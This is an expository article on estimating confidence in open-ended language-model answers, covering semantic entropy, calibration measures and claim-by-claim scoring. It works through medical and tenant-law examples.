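# Estimating confidence in open-ended AI answers that cannot be checked automatically

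## What confidence means when no answer key exists

A large language model writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Many people ask these models medical and legal questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT alone about health. The replies often run to several paragraphs, and some of what they contain is wrong. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to produce a number or label for how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be wrong, without looking up the correct answer. Researchers have mostly developed it on short questions with known answers. Advice to a patient or a tenant rarely comes with an answer key, and without one it is hard to say what the estimate measures.

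### Three kinds of statement

Suppose a family doctor asks a model about a patient who has diabetes and a recent breast biopsy, and gets this (invented) reply:

> The blood test of 3 March confirmed type 2 diabetes. Metformin would be a suitable drug for her. The biopsy shows atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, rather than a harmless change.

A tenant who has left a furnished apartment in California asks about a deposit that the landlord kept because of a worn sofa, and reads:

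> Your landlord had 21 days after you moved out to return the deposit or document the deductions. You can write a letter asking for the money and enclose photographs of the apartment. The state of the sofa is normal wear and tear, so the landlord cannot charge you for it.

Each reply mixes statements of three kinds.

| Kind of statement | Clinical reply | Legal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact that nobody has checked | The blood test confirmed type 2 diabetes | The landlord had 21 days |
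| Point with several acceptable answers | Metformin is a suitable drug | Enclose photographs |
| Contested judgement | The biopsy shows atypia | The sofa shows normal wear and tear |

The blood test is in the patient's record, and the 21-day limit is in published guidance, including the Berkeley Rent Board's. Metformin is one of several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses this question as an example and lists two other classes of drug, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, as plausible too. Similarly, the Berkeley guidance accepts photographs, witness statements or both, so a reply that suggested witness statements would have been no worse.

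A judgement is contested when competent experts disagree and no available fact settles the question. Pathologists who read breast biopsies agree 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on borderline atypia, according to research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite. Under California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, a landlord can charge for replacing furniture only if the rental agreement allowed it and the damage isn't from "normal wear and tear", so somebody has to decide whether the damage to a particular sofa is normal wear and tear. If the tenant sues, the landlord has to prove that the deductions were reasonable, as Cal State Long Beach's *Know Your Rights as a California Tenant* explains. A judge will then decide, but another judge might have ruled differently.

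Courts split over wording like this. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co., the judges had to interpret "landscaping" in a dispute about an in-ground trampoline. In *False consensus bias in contract interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson gave laypeople scenarios from insurance disputes that courts had decided inconsistently. They were studying people's tendency to assume that their own reading is the common one, which is also one reason a contested judgement can pass for a plain fact.

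### What "80% confident" could mean

If every sentence in the two replies were labelled "80% confident", the label's meaning would be fairly clear for the blood test and the 21-day limit. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the usual definition, which is that probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% are true. The number describes a large collection of statements. Each statement is either true or false, so the 80% is no longer useful once the doctor has opened the record.

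A confidence number for metformin could mean at least three things: the chance that metformin is acceptable for this patient, the chance that it is the best choice, or the share of repeated answers in which the model names it. These values can differ widely. If a model alternates evenly among five acceptable drugs, it names each one 20% of the time, even though every answer is right. When a question has only one correct answer, such as what the active ingredient in Tylenol is, disagreement between answers does point to an error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses this contrast to explain why disagreement among correct answers can look just like disagreement caused by wrong ones.

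In the biopsy example, 80% could be a forecast of opinion (eight in ten pathologists would call it atypia), and in the sofa example it could be a forecast of an event (the judge will probably side with the tenant). Both forecasts can be tested, at some expense. It is much less clear what an 80% chance that the statement is *true* would mean, beyond what experts would say about it. Researchers often define the truth as a panel's majority vote, but the 80% is then a forecast of how the panel will vote.

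### Where the number comes from

Keeling and Street describe three common techniques. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to have it affirm or deny a statement and read the probability it assigns to the word "True". The third is sampling, which means asking the same question several times with some randomness and counting how often each answer appears. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 answers, the estimate is about 95%. Keeling and Street doubt that such figures reliably reveal any belief inside the model, but the figures can be useful without settling that question, as long as low numbers go with wrong answers.

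Sampling methods must detect when two differently worded answers agree. They usually test for entailment, which holds when the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. "Start metformin at a low dose" entails "start metformin", but not the reverse. Two answers that entail each other mean the same thing, and most systems use a language model to judge this. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers in this way and measures how widely they spread over different meanings.

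The techniques do not all measure the same quantity. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs Is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three methods on the same model and questions, then compared the 10% of questions that each method scored as most uncertain. Any two of these lists shared between 8% and 22% of their combined questions.

Verification checks a claim against an outside source such as a guideline, the patient's record or a case report, which none of the three techniques does. If a model gives the same wrong date in 100 answers out of 100, sampling yields full confidence, and only verification exposes the mistake. Chen and colleagues' main objection to the field is that agreement among a model's own answers measures consistency but does not directly measure correctness.

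Researchers often blur the difference between an uncertain answer and a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty, although 23 of the 24 first authors who answered a survey thought the two should be distinguished. The difference matters to the doctor, who would check the record after reading "I am not sure about the date" but would not be prompted to check a wrong date stated confidently.

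### Missing knowledge, unclear questions and disagreement

A low confidence score can have different causes. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) contrasts "Who won the championship in 2024?", which nobody can answer without knowing the sport, with a clear question about an obscure fact. Uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty from the question or the world is called aleatoric. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents*, found that popular definitions of these terms contradict each other, so plainer names are safer.

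What a system should do depends on the cause of its uncertainty. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) match missing knowledge with declining to answer or consulting an outside source, and an unclear question with asking the user what they meant. They see no obvious reason for low confidence when several answers are right.

Tomov and colleagues put the problem into a formula. Let *p\** be the true distribution over answers, meaning how likely each one is to be the right response, and let *p* be the model's distribution. Then

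$$\underbrace{CE(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{spread of the true answers}} + \underbrace{KL(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{the model's mismatch}}$$

*CE* is cross-entropy, *H* is entropy (zero when only one answer is right) and *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when the model matches the truth exactly). Suppose a model answers "metformin" half the time and "a sulfonylurea" half the time. If the two answers are equally good, *H* is log 2, about 0.69, and *KL* is zero. If only metformin is right for this patient, *H* is zero and *KL* is 0.69. The model's answers and *CE* are the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove the general result that no calculation on *p* alone can separate *H* from *KL*.

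A follow-up question can clear up an unclear question, but in practice unclear questions are hard to distinguish from real disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas studied HealthBench, a test in which physicians grade models' replies to health questions against written criteria, and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. When the question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of a split were 2.55 times those for questions without such problems. When the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, the odds barely changed (1.01 times). Some apparent expert disagreement may therefore come from missing information, though I would not rely on this too heavily.

 

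The gaps in the questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases had just two graders, and the physicians were judging replies rather than making diagnoses.

### Ranking answers and meaning the number

A useful confidence score has two separate properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A score can do well on one and badly on the other, as the following ten made-up answers show.

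| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes |
| B | 0.97 | yes |
| C | 0.95 | yes |
| D | 0.93 | no |
| E | 0.91 | yes |
| F | 0.89 | yes |
| G | 0.87 | no |
| H | 0.85 | no |
| I | 0.83 | no |
| J | 0.81 | no |

Pairing each of the five correct answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in all but two, where the wrong answer D outranks the correct answers E and F. AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, which is very good. But the average confidence is 90%, and half the answers are wrong.

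Expected calibration error, or ECE, captures that gap. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each gap by the bin's size. With bins 0.1 wide, answers A to E have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15. Answers F to J have an average confidence of 0.85 and are right 20% of the time, a gap of 0.65. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.40.

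The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

These ten answers score 0.37, where lower is better. A system that gave every answer 50% confidence would score better, at 0.25, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

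Someone who had marked the ten answers could relabel A to E as 80% and F to J as 20%. This would lower ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.16, but some of the ranking would be lost because answers within each group would tie. The relabeling also requires an answer key, and it works for later answers only if they resemble the ones already marked.

All three measures also assume that every answer is either right or wrong. Baan and colleagues tested what happens when people disagree, using sentence pairs that each had 100 human labels. They built an ideal predictor whose confidence in each label equalled the share of people who chose it. Scored against the majority label, it had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. The ideal predictor always picked the majority label, so its accuracy was 100%, but its confidence was lower because people disagreed. In the same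 way, a system that correctly reported that 60% of pathologists would see atypia in the biopsy would look 40 points underconfident.

### Answering above a cut-off

The main practical use for these scores is selective answering, where the system answers when its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise refers the question to a person. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) lists abstention, escalation and human review as things that better-calibrated confidence would make possible.

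In the table, a cut-off of 0.94 lets through A, B and C, all correct, and refers the other seven questions to a person. A cut-off of 0.90 lets through five answers, one of them wrong, and refers five, one of them correct. If a clinic has staff to review half the answers, it can refer the half with the lowest scores, and only the ranking of the scores matters. If it sets the cut-off at 0.80 because it will tolerate one error in five, the system answers all ten questions and gets five wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled past cases to choose a cut-off, aims to keep the error rate below a chosen level.

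To compare confidence scores without fixing a cut-off, researchers reject answers one by one, least confident first, and track the quality of those that remain. Goloburda and colleagues summarise the resulting curve as the improvement over random rejection divided by the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring. They stop at 75% rejected because a system that refers every answer to a person is not useful. When the question is a contested judgement, referral adds one more expert opinion, which may be useful but does not settle the matter.

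### Why research began with short questions

AUROC, ECE and the Brier score all require each answer to be marked right or wrong, which is cheap to do for thousands of short questions with reference answers. For a long answer, someone must first decide what counts as correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, warn that this choice strongly affects an experiment's conclusions, especially with free-form text. One response is to split a long answer into claims and mark each separately. Expert graders are expensive, and in HealthBench two physicians agreed only 55% to 75% of the time.

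As a result, most of the evidence comes from questions with answer keys. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods and the 22 test sets that at least two of them used. Fifteen test sets were multiple choice, counting tasks with a fixed list of labels, and only one was deliberately ambiguous. By the reviewers' criteria, none involved decisions with harmful consequences, though two consisted of medical questions. Their sample came from surveys published in 2024, but the practice of testing against known answers has continued. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) drew 50 answers per question from each of five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and marked every answer against a reference.

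Besides being convenient, short questions may also favour the methods. When only one answer is right, a model whose answers are spread over many meanings cannot be right very often, so the spread is a sign of error. Tomov and colleagues prove this. They also prove a weaker result in the other direction, that answers that agree are probably right if the model is accurate on average. Neither proof holds when several answers are acceptable.

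Good results on short questions therefore have two possible explanations. The methods may detect missing knowledge wherever it occurs, or they may work because the questions had a single answer. Whether they transfer to clinical and legal advice depends on which explanation is right. If they do transfer, a score that flags wrong trivia answers will also flag the wrong date in the doctor's reply, but not metformin, and will give the tenant a realistic idea of how a judge might see the sofa.

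## Measuring agreement in meaning across repeated answers

Plain entropy measures variation in the exact wording of the sampled answers, so it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers to "What is the capital of France?" Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning instead. It remains a standard method, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, includes it with its original grouping rule.

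### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, begin by sampling ten answers from the model, changing only the random seed. They also sample one answer with less randomness (a "temperature" of 0.1 instead of 1). They mark this answer right or wrong and use the other ten to estimate how much to trust it.

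A program then groups the ten answers one at a time, comparing each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group, and if no group fits, it starts a new one. The program also gives the question to the model that judges entailment, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

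Each group then needs a probability. A language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word it writes, given the text so far, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Adding up the answers in a group gives the group's total. Ten samples never cover everything the model might have written, so the program divides each total by the sum of all the totals, to make them add up to 1. (In practice Farquhar and colleagues also adjust for length, since long answers have tiny probabilities. They concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification.) With *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on for the groups and *x* for the question, semantic entropy is

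$$SE(x) = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Some commercial services return text without probabilities. The discrete version of the measure replaces *P*(*C*ᵢ | *x*) with the share of sampled answers that fall in group *i*, so it needs only counts. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a model how long a landlord in California has to return a deposit. Six answers give 21 days, three give 30 and one gives 14. The discrete version yields

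$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score ln 10, about 2.30. The score would also be 0.90 if six answers had given 30 days and three had given 21, because the correct answer appears nowhere in the calculation.

Now suppose that three of the six correct answers read "21 days" and the other three "21 days after the tenant moves out". The longer version entails the shorter one, but a strict judge may decide that the shorter does not entail the longer. The correct answers then split into two groups, so the group sizes become 3, 3, 3 and 1. The score rises to 1.31 even though the model's confidence in the deadline has not fallen.

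When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The day hardly matters for a trivia question, but a doctor looking for a particular blood test would need the exact date. Whoever sets the grouping rule is in effect deciding which differences matter to the reader.

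Entailment judgements can also be inconsistent. A judge may match answer A with B and B with C but not A with C, and the groups then depend on the order of comparison. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) counted such mismatches among five short answers per trivia question in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They found about one mismatched pair per 80 questions for one model and fewer for another, so this is a minor problem for short answers.

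### The 2024 results on short questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, all versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, on 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, Google searches, life sciences and elementary arithmetic problems. They withheld the source passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The models answered in a single sentence, averaging 96 characters, and GPT-4 marked each answer against a reference.

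Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy. A method that shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state, using an answer key, reached 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. Its scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

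Semantic entropy was clearly better than the alternatives, on one-sentence answers to questions that had reference answers.

All such methods are based on the idea that an answer is more likely to be right if it resembles the model's other answers. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests of this idea in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. One test compares the average similarity of correct and incorrect answers to all the other samples. They found the pattern to be widespread across eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and writing database queries. However, open-ended answers and summaries could count as correct if they shared enough words with the reference, which may favour answers phrased in the usual way.

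### Similarity scores instead of groups

A hard group boundary turns a slight difference in wording into a complete difference in meaning. Graph-based methods avoid this by giving every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. Each answer is a point in a graph and each similarity is the weight of a link. Let *W* be the table of similarities (with 1 for each answer paired with itself) and *D* the diagonal table holding each answer's total similarity to all the answers. The normalised graph Laplacian is

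$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of *L*, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, describe how easily the graph falls into pieces, and one eigenvalue is exactly zero for each piece with no links to the rest. This gives an effective number of meanings:

$$U = \sum_{k} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

When every similarity is either 0 or 1, *U* is the number of groups, which is 3 in the deposit example. If the two wordings of "21 days" have a similarity of 0.8 instead of 1, *U* rises only to 3.11. Putting them in separate groups would raise it to 4.

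The drawback is that *U* takes little account of how many answers share each meaning. *U* is 3 for groups of 8, 1 and 1 and also for groups of 4, 3 and 3, although the model's answers agree much more in the first case. Semantic entropy distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.64 for the first and 1.09 for the second.

The degree score uses the same graph but is based on the average similarity between answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also describes kernel language entropy, which converts the graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1 and computes their entropy. Many separate clusters produce several large eigenvalues and a high score, while a fully connected graph produces one dominant eigenvalue and a low score.

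*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) compares these scores on four sets of short questions, one of them biomedical. The table gives the average AUROC for each model. The last column shows the paper's own method, which lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Laplacian count | Degree | Kernel entropy | Soft groups |
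|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.828 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.821 |

With all four models, the Laplacian count did worse than semantic entropy, and the much simpler degree score did better. Softer comparison seems to help, but just estimating the number of meanings does not.

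### Fewer samples and softer groups

Sampling ten extra answers per question takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy, which starts from a prior belief about how the model's answers might be spread and updates it with each sample. If a model gives the same answer twice, the discrete version gives an entropy of 0, as though a third answer could not differ. If the Bayesian estimate assumes that two meanings are possible and that every split between them is equally likely before sampling, the expected entropy is 0.46 nats after two matching answers and 0.25 after ten.

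Their full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers and learns from 200 practice questions how many meanings to expect. It keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. Its advantage was largest with the fewest samples. On trivia questions with Llama 2, it scored 0.737 with two samples, compared with 0.670 for the discrete version, and 0.763 with five samples, compared with 0.734.

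Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues proposed a score that accounts for the answers sampling misses. If five sampled answers cover 80% of the model's probability in one case and only 40% in another, in the same proportions, semantic entropy is identical in both because dividing by the total discards the missing share. Their score spreads that share over all the possible meanings, and it rises from 1.83 to 2.20 bits between the two cases. It also treats a vague answer such as "Queen Elizabeth" as compatible with "Queen Elizabeth II". In 40 experiments with five samples each, it beat semantic entropy significantly more often than it lost, but the margins were small. On trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 with one model and from 0.786 to 0.804 with another.

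Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, did away with groups altogether. With *n* sampled answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, a similarity function *f* and a scaling constant τ, their score is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Close neighbours of answer *i* increase the inner sum, which lowers the uncertainty. If *f* is constant within groups and rules out any similarity between groups, the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy. Average AUROC over five question sets rose from 0.79 to 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 with Phi-3-mini.

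Their preferred *f* measures overlap in wording. That suits short trivia answers, but it would treat "return the deposit within 21 days" and "return the deposit within 30 days" as similar because only one word differs. Li and Du ran into a related problem with sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content. Two contradictory statements about the same topic can have similar embeddings. With their smallest model, relying almost entirely on embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.804 for relying almost entirely on entailment and 0.809 for an equal mix. Soft groups also did better than hard ones (0.809 against 0.794). Three samples were too few (0.729), but going from ten to 50 added almost nothing.

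Most of these gains are one to four AUROC points, on answers of a few words or a sentence. Nguyen and colleagues did not test answers of several sentences. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues restrict their method to short answers because any particular answer becomes less probable as it gets longer, which leads to overestimates of the missing share.

### Why whole long answers cannot be grouped

Nguyen and colleagues found that the difficulty began well before answers reached paragraph length. When Llama-3.1-8B answered general-knowledge questions, average answer length and the number of groups of answers with the same meaning had a rank correlation of 0.83, even though the averages reached only about 14 words. When every answer is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is the same for every question and carries no information.

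Two long answers entail each other only if each implies every claim in the other. Suppose there are ten correct and useful things to tell the tenant, and each reply mentions five of them at random. Two replies then have a 1 in 252 chance of making the same selection, because there are 252 ways to choose five from ten. In a set of ten replies, all ten selections will differ about 83% of the time, giving the maximum score of 2.30 even though every sentence is true.

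Farquhar and colleagues therefore apply semantic entropy to one claim at a time. Regenerating each sentence in place would not work, they explain, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession. Their procedure takes a longer route:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims, or factoids.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
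3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program groups these three answers together with the original claim and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

For the claim about the 21-day limit, one question might be "How long does the landlord have to return the deposit?" If the fresh answers are 21, 21 and 30 days, the original claim and the two 21-day answers form one group, the 30-day answer forms another, and the entropy for that question is 0.56. The grouping rule in this version is looser because it requires entailment in only one direction, as long as neither text contradicts the other, so "21 days" and "21 days after the tenant moves out" would be in the same group. If more than half of the fresh answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets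 the maximum score.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on short biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers judged to be wrong. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, either directly or after showing it the fresh answers. When the researchers discarded the claims each method rated most doubtful, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy among the remaining claims until about 20% had been discarded. Beyond that point, asking GPT-4 after showing it the fresh answers did slightly better.

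That is encouraging, but it is a small test of one model on one kind of text. The procedure also takes a lot of compute. It generates eighteen fresh answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography, in addition to the calls that split the text and write the questions.

Farquhar and colleagues name question writing as the main source of error, since the questions sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim. For example, "The blood test of 3 March confirmed type 2 diabetes" contains a date and a diagnosis. If only one of the six questions asks about the date, and its four answers all differ, that question scores 1.39. If the other five score 0, the average is only 0.23, and a wrong date could easily go undetected.

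Biographies suit the method unusually well because they consist largely of facts that can be stated as a name, a place or a date. The 21-day limit is also such a fact. The method works less well for the advice to enclose photographs, because a model asked what to send with the letter might reply "photographs", then "receipts", then "a copy of the lease", and a good suggestion would receive a high uncertainty score. It is hard even to write a suitable question about the worn sofa, since the model is instructed to avoid yes-or-no questions.

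*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 fresh answers to the original prompt instead of using the questions, sorts them by whether each one entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and takes the entropy over those three groups. This is simpler, but it treats omitting the claim as disagreement. If 12 answers give the 21-day limit and 13 never mention a deadline, the claim scores 0.69 out of a possible 1.10, just as it would if the 13 had contradicted it. If all 25 contradicted the claim, the score would be 0, the same as if all 25 had entailed it.

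### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for one type of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The researchers exclude mistakes learned from faulty training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements that training has rewarded.

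The AUROC of 0.790 is calculated over all wrong answers, whatever their cause. Farquhar and colleagues take the good result as a sign that a large share of the mistakes were arbitrary, which is reasonable for those models and questions. That share could be quite different for a newer model or for legal advice.

In an example from Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, a Falcon model said that Charles Dickens created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character. All five sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was 0, the same as when the model correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how well a heavenly body reflects light. The researchers' own uncertainty score was somewhat higher for the wrong answer (0.47 against 0.28) because the model had assigned more probability to answers that did not appear in the sample.

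Measuring agreement also requires that a model's answers vary when it is uncertain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that differ little in meaning even when they are uncertain. A model that was close to guessing could therefore give ten identical answers about the deposit.

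## Scoring a long answer claim by claim

The claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy is one of many ways to score the parts of an answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages that these methods share. A program first splits the answer into sentences or, with the help of a language model, into claims. It then gives each piece a confidence score between 0 and 1. Finally, it combines the scores into one number for the whole answer or uses them to decide which claims to keep.

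### Comparing a claim with other answers

The simplest scorer samples *m* more answers to the same question and averages the probability that each one entails the claim. If *s* is the claim, *y*ⱼ is a sampled answer and *p*ₑ is the probability of entailment, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

Suppose seven of ten sampled answers give the tenant the 21-day limit and three give 30 days. The probabilities are close to 1 for the seven and close to 0 for the three, so the 21-day claim scores about 0.7. The program splits only the original answer into claims and compares each claim with each sampled answer, so 25 claims and ten samples require 250 comparisons.

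A sampled answer may also leave out a claim's subject. Suppose ten answers recommend metformin, but only two add that people with severe kidney disease should not take it. That warning scores about 0.2. If the program instead averaged the probability that each answer does not contradict the warning, the score would be close to 1. A third version divides the probability of entailment by the combined probability of entailment and contradiction. When an answer leaves the subject out, both probabilities are tiny, so their ratio means little.

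Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims better than the other two versions for every model and question set they tried. They tested requests for biographies and for facts about mountains, nerves, chemical elements and scientific laws. The result may not extend to medical advice, because a warning that appears in two answers out of ten may just be one that the model often omits, whereas a biographical detail that rare may well be invented.

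### Matched claims, questions and graphs

A matched-unit scorer also splits the sampled answers into claims. It compares each original claim with the most similar claim in each sample, so the entailment judge doesn't have to process long texts. With 25 claims per answer and ten samples, this takes about 6,250 comparisons, so Bouchard and colleagues used it only on whole sentences. Matching is also imperfect because, as *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out, one answer may split, merge or restate a claim that another makes. If a sample gives the deposit deadline in one claim and the landlord's duty to document deductions in another, neither entails an original claim that contained both.

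Question-and-answer scorers work like the biography procedure in the previous section. Very small claims make poor questions, as in Bouchard and colleagues' example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. A sentence that lists all her professions makes a better question, because the complete list is the only right answer, but answers that give advice seldom contain such a list.

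Graph-based scorers collect all the distinct claims from all the answers and link each claim to every answer that entails it. Counting a claim's links gives the same ranking as the simplest scorer. Closeness centrality also considers how near the claim is to everything else in the graph. For *m* answers and *n* distinct claims it is

$$\frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} \mathrm{dist}(s,v)}$$

where dist(*s*, *v*) is the number of links on the shortest path from the claim to another claim or answer. The numerator is the smallest total distance possible, so the maximum is 1.

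Suppose the tenant's question gets four answers. All four give the 21-day limit, and the first three also say that the landlord must document deductions. Only the first mentions small claims court, and only the fourth mentions interest on the deposit. Each of these last two claims is supported by one answer in four, so the simplest scorer gives both 0.25. Closeness is 0.56 for small claims court and 0.50 for interest, because the first answer shares more claims with the others than the fourth does. A useful claim can therefore score lower because the rest of its answer is unusual.

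Merging the claims takes extra work, and the merged list was about three times as long as the list from a single answer. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the simplest scorer did about as well as the graphs.

### Questioning each claim separately

Comparing long answers with one another can miss an error that shapes the whole text. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a biography in which the model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Other samples contain similar accounts, but when asked only about the profession, the model gives inconsistent answers.

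Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), looks for this pattern. Like the biography procedure, it has the model answer questions about each claim (here up to three) several times without seeing the original text. The same model then estimates what percentage of these fresh answers contradict the claim or anything stated before it. If *Q*ᵢ is the set of questions about claim *c*ᵢ and *X* is the contradicted share for a question, the claim's "faithfulness" is

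$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} X_q$$

Each claim also inherits some doubt from the claims before it:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The constant λ sets how quickly the inherited doubt fades. Suppose the contradicted share is 80% for the profession and 10% for each of the next two claims, and the doubt halves with each step. The three weights are then 0.80, 0.50 and 0.35. IUQ multiplies the weight by a score based on how many sampled answers entail the claim. (The published formula uses the share that *do* entail it, which would give a claim with no support an uncertainty of zero. Presumably the intended factor is the share that do not.)

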